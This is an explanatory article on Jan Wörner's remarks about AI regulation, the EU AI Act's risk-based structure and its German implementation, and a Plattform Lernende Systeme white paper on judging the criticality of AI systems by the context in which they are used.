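# Jan Wörner on the EU AI Act and how to regulate AI

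## Wörner, his two organisations and the AI Act

Jan Wörner is a German civil engineer who ran the European Space Agency from 2015 to 2021 and then led acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering. He favoured common European rules for artificial intelligence (AI), warned against overregulation, and recommended certification, in which an independent body confirms that a system meets a stated standard. He took these positions while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which has been in force since 1 August 2024.

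Wörner has made only a few short remarks on the subject. The main ones are a foreword to a progress report in 2022, a quotation in a press release in May 2023 and a conference appearance that June. He is not quoted mentioning the AI Act by name in any of them. His views on the law can only be inferred from these general remarks and from what two organisations published while he held office in them. Other people wrote most of those publications, so it matters who held which office and when.

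### Career and offices

Wörner studied civil engineering and earned his doctorate at TU Darmstadt. He worked for an engineering consultancy, and in Japan he researched the earthquake safety of nuclear power plants. He became a professor at Darmstadt in 1990, was president of the university from 1995 to 2007, and then chaired the German Aerospace Center until he moved to the space agency. His career has been in nuclear safety, aviation and spaceflight rather than AI research or law. Outside checks on a system before use are routine in those fields, which may be part of why certification appealed to him.

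The Executive Board of acatech elected Wörner president on 19 March 2021, with immediate effect (acatech, 2021). He stayed until the end of June 2025, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Jan Wörner new FIAS Director*, which reported his move to the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies (FIAS).

His other office, co-chair of Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform", here "the Plattform"), is harder to date. The Plattform is a network of nearly 200 AI experts with its office at acatech, and one of acatech's two presidents always holds this seat. Karl-Heinz Streibich, the president from the business side, held it in December 2020, when Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI gestalten* (2020) quoted him as co-chair. Reinhard Ploss became acatech president in March 2022 and also took the seat. On 13 December 2022 acatech (2022) announced that Ploss was resigning the presidency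 for family reasons, but acatech's *With AI to sustainable growth* (2022), a press release of the same day, still listed him as the Plattform's co-chair. He chaired a meeting there with the research minister at the end of January 2023 (acatech, *Steering Committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme*, 2023). acatech's *What rules does AI need?* (2023) quotes Wörner as co-chair on 15 May 2023, so he took over at some point in the three and a half months between.

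He handed the co-chair's seat and the presidency to the computer security researcher Claudia Eckert on 1 July 2025. The announcement by Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025) refers to the end of a "four-year term", which fits his time as president, but he was co-chair for a little over two years. He had therefore not yet become co-chair during roughly the first two years of the AI Act negotiations. The Plattform's 2021 white paper on judging risk by where a system is used also came out well before he took the role.

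In the foreword to Plattform Lernende Systeme's 2022 progress report, *Mit KI zu Innovation und nachhaltigem Wachstum*, which he signed as president of acatech, Wörner asked that regulation put up no unnecessary barriers. The foreword also has a passage near the end about getting people excited about a future with AI. The press release for the report has almost the same passage in English, but as a quotation from Ploss. The office probably drafted the text for Ploss and Wörner signed it after Ploss resigned, though the two may have shared a draft from the start. Staff often write forewords, and Wörner put his name to this one, so it is fair to hold him to its content but unwise to read much into its exact wording.

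### acatech and the Plattform

The federal government and Bavaria have given acatech a mandate to advise politicians and the public on technology. The organisation began in 2002 as a council for the engineering sciences and became the national academy in 2007. Unusually for an academy, it gives business a formal role. Its scientific members, of whom there were 665 in October 2023, are elected for their research. Its Senate consists of people from technology companies, industry associations and the large research organisations, and had 112 individual and corporate members at the end of 2023. Each side has its own president, and Wörner was president of the scientific side. Twelve of the eighteen seats on the Executive Board belong to the scientific side and six to the Senate, according to acatech's *Annual report 2023*.

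Most of the money is public. The federal government, the sixteen Länder (the German states) jointly, and Bavaria on its own account each pay a third of the core funding, which came to 3.75 million euros in 2021 according to acatech's *Transparency* page. Project funding is several times larger. In Research in Germany's *Academies of sciences and humanities*, a guide to the country's research institutions, the budget for 2022 is 23.3 million euros:

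- 3.8 million in core funding
- 14.6 million in public project funding
- 3.5 million from the EU
- 1.4 million from private project funders

The German parliament's lobby register has somewhat different figures for the same year. In the *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), acatech declared about 13.5 million euros of public project money, only about 0.6 million from the EU, and no gifts above 20,000 euros. The entry does not explain the large difference in the EU figures. Still, by the guide's figures, private funders paid about 6 percent of the budget. Any influence companies have at acatech comes mainly through their seats and much less through their money.

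Public project funding also means that acatech works closely with ministries. One example is MISSION KI, a joint initiative with the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport to develop methods for testing AI. Another is the Plattform, which the research ministry founded in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech and the Hightech-Forum, a body that advised the government on innovation policy. The Plattform's members are unpaid and come from research, business and civil society. Its paid staff work in an office at acatech, and acatech's public project funding most likely covers the cost of that office.

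Since 2017 the research minister and an acatech president have co-chaired the expert network by virtue of their offices, because the ministry set it up that way. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, the minister for most of Wörner's time as co-chair, gave a fuller reason for the minister's involvement in her foreword to the 2022 progress report. Her ministry was investing heavily in AI research and wanted the results to reach practice faster. She thought this would work only if people accepted the technology, and that they would accept it only after an open discussion of the risks as well as the opportunities.

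The ministry also appoints every member of the steering committee, which sets the Plattform's direction. Plattform Lernende Systeme's 2024/2025 progress report, *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025), lists fourteen committee members, eight of whom worked for companies, including SAP, Bosch and the translation firm DeepL. In the same report the Plattform describes itself as an independent broker, and the working groups below the committee include ethicists, lawyers and at least one trade unionist. But the Plattform's declared purpose is to help Germany become a leading supplier of trustworthy AI. One would expect people in such a network to ask how to regulate AI without losing the industry, and Wörner framed the matter that way too.

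### Who speaks in a white paper

The Plattform publishes a good deal on regulation, but not all of it can be read as Wörner's opinion. Seven working groups, on subjects from robotics to health care, write the discussion papers and guidelines. The steering committee suggests themes, and the office coordinates the work and publishes the results. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Vertrauen in KI-basierte Mobilität* (2024), a white paper on trust in AI-based transport, for example, credits experts led by the mobility group, with help from members of the group on security, law and ethics.

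The chairs do have some influence. According to the Munich research institute fortiss, the Plattform appointed new leaders to several working groups under the chairmanship of Stark-Watzinger and Ploss, and anyone who helps choose the leaders has some influence over what the groups write about. But that doesn't mean the chairs write the papers. When the steering committee wanted to take a position itself, it wrote its own paper, such as the one on Germany's future with AI that Plattform Lernende Systeme announced in 2020. A working-group paper is good evidence of what experts close to Wörner thought, but it is evidence of his own view only where he said the same thing himself.

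### How the AI Act works

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to turn it into their own laws. In this sense it is already the common European rulebook that Wörner wanted. It takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The rules depend mostly on how a system is used and much less on the technique behind it. The same image recognition method can be free of special duties in an app that sorts holiday photos but subject to strict ones in a device that looks for tumours.

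Summaries of the Act usually distinguish four levels.

| Level of risk | What the Act requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | A ban | Scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them worse in unrelated settings because of the score |
| High | Set requirements before sale or use, and monitoring afterwards | Software that filters job applications |
| Limited | Openness towards the people affected | A chatbot, whose users must learn that they are dealing with a machine |
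| Minimal | No special requirements for the system | A spam filter |

Most of the text deals with high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift, or if it serves a purpose listed in the Act's third annex. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A provider can take a listed system out of the category by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of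 accuracy and security.

Sorting real products into these levels is difficult. For *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), researchers took the AI products and projects from Germany that the Plattform lists and, with experts in computer science and law, assigned each one to a class under the first draft of the law. They concluded that the draft needed more concrete wording. The study started from a dispute between people who feared the law would be too open to interpretation to be useful and others who feared it would block innovation. Wörner's warning was part of the same dispute.

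Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For most of the purposes on the list, the provider does this check itself. An independent body, called a notified body, must check biometric systems unless the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. For medical devices and similar products, the AI check becomes part of the inspection that the product already needs. A conformity assessment is therefore often weaker than the certification that Wörner recommended.

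Harmonised standards supply technical detail where the Act is general. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, for example, and engineers need to know how to measure it. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write technical standards on such points and publishes references to the ones it accepts. If a provider follows an accepted standard, authorities assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The standards are voluntary, but a provider who doesn't use them has to show compliance some other way, usually with more work and less certainty. The standards were not ready when the Act entered into force.

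General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have their own rules. The 2021 draft sorted systems by their intended purpose, but a model that can write code, poems and medical advice has no single purpose. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) noted in *Stellungnahme*, written for a hearing in the German parliament, that the rules for generative AI were still under negotiation in May 2023. In the final text, every provider of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must also test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious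 incidents. These rules apply in addition to the four risk levels, so a firm that builds recruitment software on someone else's model is still responsible for a high-risk system.

### From proposal to law

The table lists the main steps of the legislation and the acatech president who co-chaired the Plattform at the time of each.

| Date | Step | Co-chair from acatech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | Streibich |
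| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agrees its position | Ploss |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament votes on its position | Wörner |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reach a political agreement | Wörner |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament adopts the Act | Wörner |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council adopts the Act | Wörner |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Wörner |

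Under the version of the AI Act that entered into force in August 2024, the bans were to apply from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, and most of the rest from August 2026.

Wörner's remarks all fall in the first half of the table. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Leading the way* reports that he supported certification at a Plattform conference in Berlin on 14 June 2023. The Parliament voted that same day, and the political agreement came six months later. Whatever he meant by overregulation, he was warning about a law whose final text did not yet exist, and whose rules for models like ChatGPT were among the parts still undecided.

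## The warning against overregulation

Wörner's two fullest statements on regulation are the foreword to the Plattform's 2022 progress report and a quotation in a press release of 15 May 2023. He warns against excessive rules in both. In the foreword, he argues that nobody can know in advance all the rules a new technology needs. His concern in the press release is that tough restrictions could make Germany less competitive as a place to do business.

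### The foreword to the progress report

Wörner begins the foreword with the climate crisis, population growth and geopolitical tension, and describes AI as a technology that opens new ways of dealing with them. The highest goal, he writes, must be that digital technologies serve people and respect our values. He adds that, as with many technologies of the future, it is in principle impossible to formulate all the "Randbedingungen" beforehand. This is the engineering term for boundary conditions, the values that must be fixed before an equation has a definite solution. He concludes that regulation must put up no unnecessary barriers and should create room for innovation, so that people can learn together where AI creates value and where they should set limits. He presents this as the philosophy of the Plattform since 2017.

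As with the rest of the foreword, it is unclear who wrote these sentences. They do not appear in the press release in which acatech quoted Ploss, so nothing ties them to him directly. Still, if the foreword's ending came from a text prepared for Ploss, the middle probably did too. The edition signed by Wörner, on Plattform Lernende Systeme's website, is dated May 2023 in its imprint, so it is a revision of the December 2022 report. The summary on the academy's website, acatech's *With AI to Innovation and Sustainable Growth*, also repeats the sentence about technology serving people without naming an author, as one would expect of a text written in the office. The view in the foreword belonged to the two organisations at least as much as to Wörner.

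### The statement of 15 May 2023

There is no such doubt about the second statement, which acatech attributes to Wörner alone. ChatGPT had been public for less than six months, and politicians were calling for rules on generative AI. The Plattform responded with a web service on how to regulate AI, which covered voluntary commitments by companies and industries as well as laws. It offered short statements by the network's experts, reading tips, and an overview of existing guides and test catalogues. It also described in more detail the AI Act and the AI standardisation roadmap of DIN, the German Institute for Standardization. The Plattform cleared all the expert statements for journalists to use, so the service was meant to provide material for public debate and did not commit the network to one position.

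In the press release for the launch, Wörner says that standards and norms protect both people and companies from the risks of AI. He then calls for "the right balance" between tough restrictions and the promotion of innovation in Germany. His strongest known statement on the subject follows, that "Overregulation must be avoided at all costs". He ends with the aim of inspiring confidence in the technology and the hope that uniform European rules will lead to a quality seal.

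Wörner can't have meant "at all costs" literally, because he had asked for a balance one sentence earlier. He presumably gave the quotation in German, where "unbedingt vermeiden" is an everyday phrase that a translator could render as "avoid at all costs" or "be sure to avoid". The milder reading better fits the rest of the quotation and his opening point that companies are among those the rules protect.

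The warning was common that spring. Five days earlier, Bavaria's digital minister, Judith Gerlach, had appealed to members of the European Parliament not to regulate European AI to death, and to start from the opportunities rather than from fear (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Digitalministerin Gerlach appelliert an die EU-Abgeordneten*, 2023). Wörner was also repeating, in sharper words, a settled view in his network. In a white paper on certification, Plattform Lernende Systeme had already asked for procedures that guarantee certain standards while avoiding overregulation.

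### The argument and its gaps

Put together, the two statements give roughly this argument:

1. AI should serve people and respect their values, and common rules help to ensure that it does.
2. Nobody can state in advance all the conditions that AI has to meet for this.
3. People find out where limits belong by developing and using the technology.
4. Rules that are too strict prevent some of this development and use, and they weaken Germany as a business location.
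5. Lawmakers should therefore set common standards but leave room for experiment, and take particular care not to overregulate.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the Commission published its draft in April 2021. But the premise supports making rules easy to revise rather than having few of them. A strict law would meet that need if lawmakers could amend it quickly.

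The third premise is weaker, because it assumes that people notice harm in time and can undo it. This is reasonable for a robot in a test hall but less so for software that screens job applications, since a rejected applicant seldom learns what the software did and the employer has little reason to find out. Some limits are also known before any experiment, such as that an employer should not reject people for their ethnic origin.

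A different problem with the conclusion is that nearly everyone can agree with it, because overregulation means too much regulation by definition. Wörner names no article of the AI Act as excessive, and he offers no measure, such as cost per system or the number of abandoned products, for judging whether a law has gone too far. Neither statement addresses general-purpose models specifically, although ChatGPT prompted the second. Politicians noticed the same gap in the wider debate, and one of the questions Hacker answered for the German parliament in 2023 was where regulation becomes overregulation.

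A rule can be defined as excessive if the harm it does to innovation outweighs the protection it provides. Testing the warning then requires evidence of how many systems the rules affect, how much compliance costs, and what harm the rules prevent.

### How many systems the draft would have covered

The best evidence on the number of systems comes from the Plattform's collection of German AI projects. Two of the researchers behind *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* had spoken in favour of regulation before a commission of the German parliament in February 2020. Others objected that any regulation would probably be too much, and neither side had numbers. The researchers were therefore not neutral, but their method was open enough for others to repeat.

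The team started with 760 entries it had received in autumn 2019, in which companies and research groups described their own projects. It removed duplicates and entries that were too vague or described no particular use. Two computer scientists and a lawyer then classified the rest independently, in batches of 50, and met after each batch to settle their differences. If a system fitted several classes, they chose the strictest. They dropped 21 systems they could not agree on, which left 514.

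| Class under the draft of April 2021 | Systems | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | 0 | 0% |
| High-risk | 160 | 31.1% |
| Duties of openness only | 39 | 7.6% |
| Low-risk | 315 | 61.3% |

The researchers concluded that their findings for this collection did not confirm the fear of overregulation. More than six in ten systems would have had no new duties. Of the 160 high-risk systems, 98 were medical devices, which already faced strict rules. The researchers counted 135 as high-risk because they belonged to products under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices, machinery and vehicles. Only 25, or about 5 percent of the whole sample, qualified because of the Act's own list of sensitive purposes, such as hiring or law enforcement.

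These figures count against the idea that the law holds back AI in general, but whether a law is excessive depends on how heavy its duties are, not only on how many systems it covers. A law that covers a third of all systems could still be too heavy for that third. For a maker of medical devices, the important question is how much of the new work repeats work the firm already does, which a count of systems can't show.

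The researchers acknowledged that the sample has limits too. Participation was voluntary, people with a dubious system have little reason to advertise it, and few public authorities had entered theirs. The entries also date from before the boom in generative AI. The team had to discard many entries that described a technology without a particular use, and noted that most of these might fall under the rules for general-purpose AI that the Council had since added. So the study is least informative about the kind of AI that prompted Wörner's statement.

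The difficulty of classifying the cases may be more informative than the shares. All three reviewers chose the same class before any discussion in 60.5 percent of cases, against 26 percent expected by chance. In 139 of the 514 cases, at least one of them marked "not sure". Often the reason was a short description or an unfamiliar technology, but in the 21 unresolved cases it was mostly the wording of the draft. Eight of these depended on the meaning of "safety component". One was a hearing aid that uses AI to suppress noise, which could be seen as a safety function or as just what a hearing aid does. Three more were programs that predict when a machine will need maintenance. Such a program is not a safety component if ordinary inspections will catch the fault when it fails, but it becomes one if the operator comes to trust it and drops the inspections. Another six cases depended on what counts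 as "interaction" with a person.

A small company with a borderline product and no lawyer would have had more difficulty than this team. That is a real drawback of regulation, but it comes from vague rules, and milder rules would not remove it.

### Legal certainty and the consumer's side

Supporters of the Act argue that clear rules help innovation. A company that knows the requirements in advance can plan a product and raise money for it, and a hospital or bank can buy the product without judging the technology from scratch. A single European law also saves the company from adapting its product to 27 national ones. In an interview in Plattform Lernende Systeme's 2024/2025 progress report, the legal scholar Ruth Janal, a member of the Plattform, describes this as an important advantage that people often overlook. *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024), the Plattform's short guide to the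 law, lists legal certainty as a benefit and hampered innovation as a challenge.

The argument works only if the rules are clear. At a Science Media Center press briefing in early 2026, Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law in Vienna, approved of the risk-based approach but called the Act's definition of an AI system completely unclear. She thought the Commission's guidelines had made it worse. This is a serious defect, because a company has to know whether it has an AI system before any other part of the law matters. Patrick Glauner, who teaches AI at the technical university in Deggendorf and had helped write a legal commentary on the Act, said the commentary needed twenty or thirty pages to explain the few lines of the definition. He thought companies needed checklists of a few pages for their own industry, even if these made them only 95 percent sure.

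Consumers have reason to want strict rules because they bear the harm when a system gets things wrong. A bank chooses the software that scores a loan applicant, and the applicant can neither inspect it nor pick another. If the score is wrong, the applicant may never find out, and would struggle to prove it in court. Compensation afterwards is a poor remedy in such cases, which is the reason for requiring checks before a system is used. Consumers also have reason to think the Act covers too little. The researchers who sorted the Plattform's list wondered whether every system in the lowest class was really harmless, citing smart-home applications. They also pointed out that the draft let the Commission add new high-risk uses only within the eight areas already listed, a restriction the final Act kept. If people are to learn from experience where limits belong, as the foreword proposes, tightening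 the law should be as easy as relaxing it.

Wörner's balance also changes when the state uses AI. At the same briefing, Hacker noted that supervising AI in policing and prosecution has less to do with bringing products to market than with fundamental rights. Regulation puts less innovation at risk there, and a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty, so a general warning against overregulation gives little guidance for such uses.

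### What compliance costs

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that the requirements would cost about 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk system worth around 170,000 euros, and that verifying compliance would cost another 3,000 to 7,500 euros, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The Commission was forecasting the costs of its own proposal, and an average doesn't show how costs differ between firms. A large manufacturer already has quality-management staff and procedures and can spread the expense over many products, while a start-up with a single product has to build all of this first.

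Corina Apachiţe, who heads AI at the car supplier AUMOVIO and leads one of the Plattform's working groups, describes the burden on a large firm in the same interview as Janal. The AI Act's duties to document AI components add to existing ones and could make products more expensive. Suppliers and carmakers have to coordinate more closely, sometimes with joint risk analyses. She also fears that fitting AI into the industry's traditional processes will slow innovation so much that some products will be out of date when production starts. But part of that delay comes from the car industry's long development cycles, which existed before the Act. Apachiţe still calls the Act a wake-up call and an opportunity, and expects firms that comply early to gain an advantage because customers will trust them more. Her industry has long experience with safety standards, so it is better prepared than most.

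Janal accepts that compliance can be hard. For instance, the Act requires representative training data, but data protection law sometimes hinders its use. She is more concerned about enforcement. International technology companies have often ignored European data protection and competition rules, she says, so the EU must apply its law effectively and strengthen its own AI industry. If it fails to enforce the Act, honest firms will bear the cost of compliance and the public will get little protection.

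Neither of them gives figures, and there is little evidence of lost innovation. When the moderator of the Science Media Center's briefing asked Glauner for an example, he described companies that give up on AI altogether because they fear that something is now forbidden. He tells them to go ahead because there are few prohibitions. Wendehorst spoke of a communication disaster. She said the Commission had wanted a lean law, but the public now heard of a monster that makes AI development in Europe impossible, which she said was untrue. If they are right, part of the damage comes from the Act's reputation, and warnings that name no particular rule, like Wörner's, may have added to that damage.

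### German implementation and the Digital Omnibus

Although the AI Act applies directly, each member state has to decide which authorities enforce it. Germany was late in doing so, which Hacker attributed to the change of government. A ministry draft from autumn 2025 gave most of the work to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications and energy networks. Hacker liked the plan to give companies a single contact point and to keep using the specialist authorities for fields such as medical devices and finance. But he thought the draft might breach EU law because it gave a new chamber at the agency, instead of the data protection authorities, supervision of biometrics, law enforcement and the courts. He also warned against underfunding the regulator to spare business, since an authority without staff can't advise companies either. Glauner worried that Germany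 would apply the law more strictly than its neighbours, some of which might hardly enforce it.

Holger Hanselka, president of the research organisation Fraunhofer and a former member of the Plattform's steering committee, commented similarly to Wörner on the same draft. According to Fraunhofer, he asked for "kluge Regulierung statt Bürokratie" (smart regulation instead of bureaucracy). The Act was already law by then, so he was referring to how Germany would carry it out.

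The regulatory sandbox is the part of the Act closest to the foreword's idea of learning together. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's guidance before putting it on the market. The Act requires every member state to have at least one. In March 2026, the digital ministry of the state of Hesse reported on a pilot project for such a sandbox, which it had run with the Bundesnetzagentur and the federal data protection commissioner (HMD, 2026). Sandboxes give companies room to experiment without exempting them from supervision, which is broadly what Wörner had asked for.

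The Commission made a larger concession in November 2025, when it proposed changes to the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The Commission therefore proposed delaying the requirements until standards or similar aids were available, but no later than December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also wanted to extend some of the relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones. As of March 2026, the proposal still needed the consent of the Parliament and the Council. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the dates now in force.

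Judging by the proposal as it stood then, Wörner was partly right. Lawmakers had fixed a deadline before anyone had worked out the technical details, the kind of mistake the foreword warns about. But the Commission proposed to keep the risk levels and the core requirements for high-risk systems, so it was conceding that the timetable was wrong, not that the rules were too strict. The delay came from missing standards, and Wörner favoured standards. The high-risk requirements had not yet begun to apply, so nobody could point to harm from them in operation. Wendehorst thought it was too early to judge how the Act works in practice.

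The revision also gave people who wanted more rules a chance to push for them. Hacker expected the Omnibus negotiations to include much discussion of "nudification", the use of AI to turn pictures of real people into nude images, after a public controversy over the chatbot Grok. The demand for this new limit came from experience with the technology, which is also a way to learn where limits belong.

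## Judging risk by where a system is used

Wörner wanted people to learn where AI needs limits, but he never said how lawmakers should decide which uses need strict rules. Experts in the Plattform had already addressed this question in November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Their paper, *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, set out criteria for deciding which uses of AI need rules in advance. The media ethicist Jessica Heesen, the cryptographer Jörn Müller-Quade and Stefan Wrobel, head of a Fraunhofer institute for data analysis, wrote it with twelve co-authors. These co-authors, who did not include Wörner, were mostly professors, but three worked for Infineon, Deutsche Telekom and the security firm secunet.

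"Kritikalität" (criticality) in the title means how much harm an AI system could do in the setting where it is used. The group treated it as another name for what the Commission calls risk. They wanted rules that would ensure quality and encourage innovation without overregulation, a word Wörner used eighteen months later.

They concluded that the Commission was right to grade its rules by risk, but that this was "necessary, but not sufficient" for making AI trustworthy. Any grading simplifies a great deal, and harm from systems that learn is hard to foresee, so people also need protection that takes effect once a system is in use.

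### The criteria

The basic idea came from two of the co-authors, the computer scientists Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft. In 2019 they sorted decision-making software into five classes, ranging from no requirements to a ban, according to how much harm it could do and how easily people could get a wrong decision corrected. The Plattform's earlier paper on certification also used a version of these two criteria.

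The Commission's draft contained criteria for judging whether a use was high-risk. The white paper groups them under two headings, possible harm and the freedom of action left to the individual, and adds several more criteria.

| | Already in the draft | Added by the white paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of harm | Harm already caused or feared, how far its effects reach, whether it could hit many people or take several forms | Harm to society as well as to individuals, and immaterial harm such as discrimination |
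| Likelihood of harm | Number of users | How often they use the system, how long a dangerous situation lasts, how well the user can contain it |
| Freedom of action | Dependence on the result, vulnerability, whether the result can be reversed, legal remedies, protection under existing EU law | Ways to opt out or change settings, ability to make an informed choice, choice of providers |

Nobody knows in advance how often a learning system will cause harm, so the number of users and the frequency of use serve as a proxy. How well a user can contain a danger depends largely on whether the system is connected to others, because a connected system can pass on false information that other systems then use in their own decisions.

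A right to opt out does little to protect freedom of action if people don't understand the system well enough to exercise that right. Reversibility differs greatly between settings, since a customer can return a wrong online order but nobody can undo a death. Criticality also rises if one company has a monopoly or if the state requires people to use the system.

Heesen and colleagues propose that assessors grade each factor separately by the sector's standards, then combine the grades. Two linked AI systems count as a new system that needs its own assessment. Criticality can be written as a function C(H, F) that rises with the possible harm H and falls with the freedom of action F. But the group gave no weights or thresholds, so their method clearly ranks two systems only if one could do at least as much harm as the other and leaves people no more freedom. It doesn't determine whether a very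 dangerous system that people can avoid is more critical than a mildly harmful one that they can't.

The group admitted that it could not yet turn the concept into fixed levels. The car industry has done so for electronic safety, where the standard ISO 26262 sorts functions into four levels with increasingly strict requirements. In an interview in the paper, Werner Damm, a safety researcher and co-author, explains that setting such levels is difficult for learning systems because engineers can trace which failures would lead to an accident but cannot reliably calculate how probable wrong decisions are.

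### The same software in two settings

In the press release for acatech's *AI regulation* (2021), Heesen gave the example of software that detects hate speech, which seems fairly harmless but which a totalitarian state could use to find and suppress criticism. The same software could flag readers' comments for a newspaper's moderator or help such a state trace and arrest its critics.

| | Newspaper | Totalitarian state |
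| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | A comment disappears | People lose their freedom, and others stop speaking openly |
| Likelihood and control | The moderator can correct an error or switch the software off | The software feeds police databases, where errors spread |
| Freedom of action | The reader can complain or publish elsewhere | Nobody can opt out or appeal |
| Criticality | Low | Very high |
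| Regulation | None, or a duty to disclose the use of AI | A ban |

The last row follows from the group's general rule that regulation should increase with criticality, up to a ban. The table shows an easy case because the two settings differ on every criterion. A harder example from the press release compares trading software that sells shares automatically with software that only recommends a sale to the owner. The owner could lose the same amount either way, but the automatic version is more critical because it leaves less room to intervene, and none in high-frequency trading. The criteria don't show whether the difference is large enough to justify legal duties. Under the AI Act, neither version is high-risk because share trading is not on the list of sensitive purposes.

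### Complaints and liability

Because a check in advance can't catch everything, Heesen and colleagues asked for quick, effective and easy-to-use procedures for complaints, for instance about software that discriminates against someone. They also wanted people to be able to check what happens to their data after they consent to its use. Lawmakers would have to set up these protections before the systems come into use.

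Liability needed clear rules too. The group distinguished the provider who makes a system, the user who works with it, such as a doctor, and the person affected, such as a patient. Responsibility should fall on whoever can best assess, bear or remove the risk. The draft made one identifiable business legally responsible for the finished product as a whole. The white paper proposes a finer division, which Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, in *Criticality of AI systems in their respective application contexts*, summarise in English:

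- **Between businesses**, a contract may pass responsibility from the provider to the company using the system. There are exceptions for sensitive areas such as hiring, medicine and critical infrastructure.
- **Between a business and a consumer**, the provider can't hand over responsibility wholesale. The regulator decides by criticality, and by whether consumers know about the system and can avoid it. A smart fridge, for example, should order food only with its owner's explicit permission, ideally within a set price or quantity.
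- **Between the state and the public**, the authority bears full responsibility and must be able to explain its AI-supported decisions at any time.

The rule for businesses is hard to reconcile with the principle behind it. A small firm that buys software from a large provider usually can't inspect it, yet the contract could make the small firm responsible for the results. The provider can assess the risk better and has more power over the terms of the contract. The proposal treats consumers better, because the group suggested limiting freedom of contract where criticality is high, so that responsibility stays with the manufacturer except in cases such as gross negligence by the user.

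### Where the experts wanted more regulation

Several of these demands went beyond the draft, and some of the firmest came from people at companies in the network. Detlef Houdeau, a senior director at Infineon, said in his interview that every AI system should have an emergency stop, however low its criticality. The draft required one only for high-risk systems. He also advised against automated decisions where one provider has a monopoly and errors could do great harm. Thomas Schauf of Deutsche Telekom considered the German rules on critical infrastructure insufficient for AI, partly because they cover only certain sectors. Both men were giving their own opinions.

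In other respects the group asked for less. It applied its criteria only to systems that learn, a narrower definition of AI than the Commission's. Where the state saw no need for mandatory rules, the group wanted companies or developers to judge for themselves how critical a system was. Wrobel and his Fraunhofer colleague Maximilian Poretschkin warned against overregulating non-critical systems. Wörner's statement of May 2023 therefore doesn't fully reflect the views of his network, whose experts wanted lighter rules for harmless uses but more protection for people who can't avoid dangerous ones.

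### The cost in legal certainty

The draft relied mainly on a list of purposes, which a company could consult before developing a product. The white paper argues for judging each system individually instead. This can exempt a harmless system on the list and cover a dangerous one outside it, but it makes the result harder to predict. Market structure is a difficult criterion for companies to plan around, because a product could become more critical when a competitor closes down, even though its maker has changed nothing.

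The ethicist Peter Dabrock, a co-author, raised a related objection in the paper. He argued that if criticality depends on both the setting and what the system learns, and both keep changing, regulators must either write very detailed rules to keep up, which will hamper innovation, or rely mainly on liability and consumer protection after the fact. In the second case, he doubted that criticality would add much beyond a first rough check. He also feared that a risk grade, especially one with a certificate, would give people a false sense of security.

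His colleagues could reply that they never meant the grade to be used alone, and that existing technical standards would give assessors a firm basis for their work in each sector. A list doesn't guarantee certainty either, as the disagreements in the *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* showed. But a company still wouldn't know how to weigh the criteria, so it couldn't predict its own duties.

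Lawmakers faced a similar choice in 2023, when the Council and Parliament wanted to exempt some systems on the list. AlgorithmWatch's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023) reproduces a joint statement of 7 September in which 118 organisations objected, mainly because developers could decide for themselves whether the strict rules applied to them. In the version published by Amnesty International, the signatories also predicted "high legal uncertainty", different interpretations across member states, and authorities without the staff to check developers' judgements. The objection applies less to the white paper, which would have let the state assess systems under mandatory rules or choose who does so.

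The Council of the EU (2023) proposed a compromise that kept the list as the default but allowed exceptions for systems without significant risk. According to Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act*, the leading members of Parliament kept the exceptions despite criticism from Parliament's legal office. Under the final text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a provider who claims an exception must document the reasons, register the system and show authorities the assessment on request.

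This gives companies more certainty than the white paper's method would, but individual judgement can now only remove a system from the high-risk class. A system with an unlisted purpose doesn't count as high-risk, even in a critical setting, unless it falls under the product safety rules or the Commission extends the list. A cautious provider can treat every doubtful system as high-risk, but Bertolini and his co-authors call that very burdensome.

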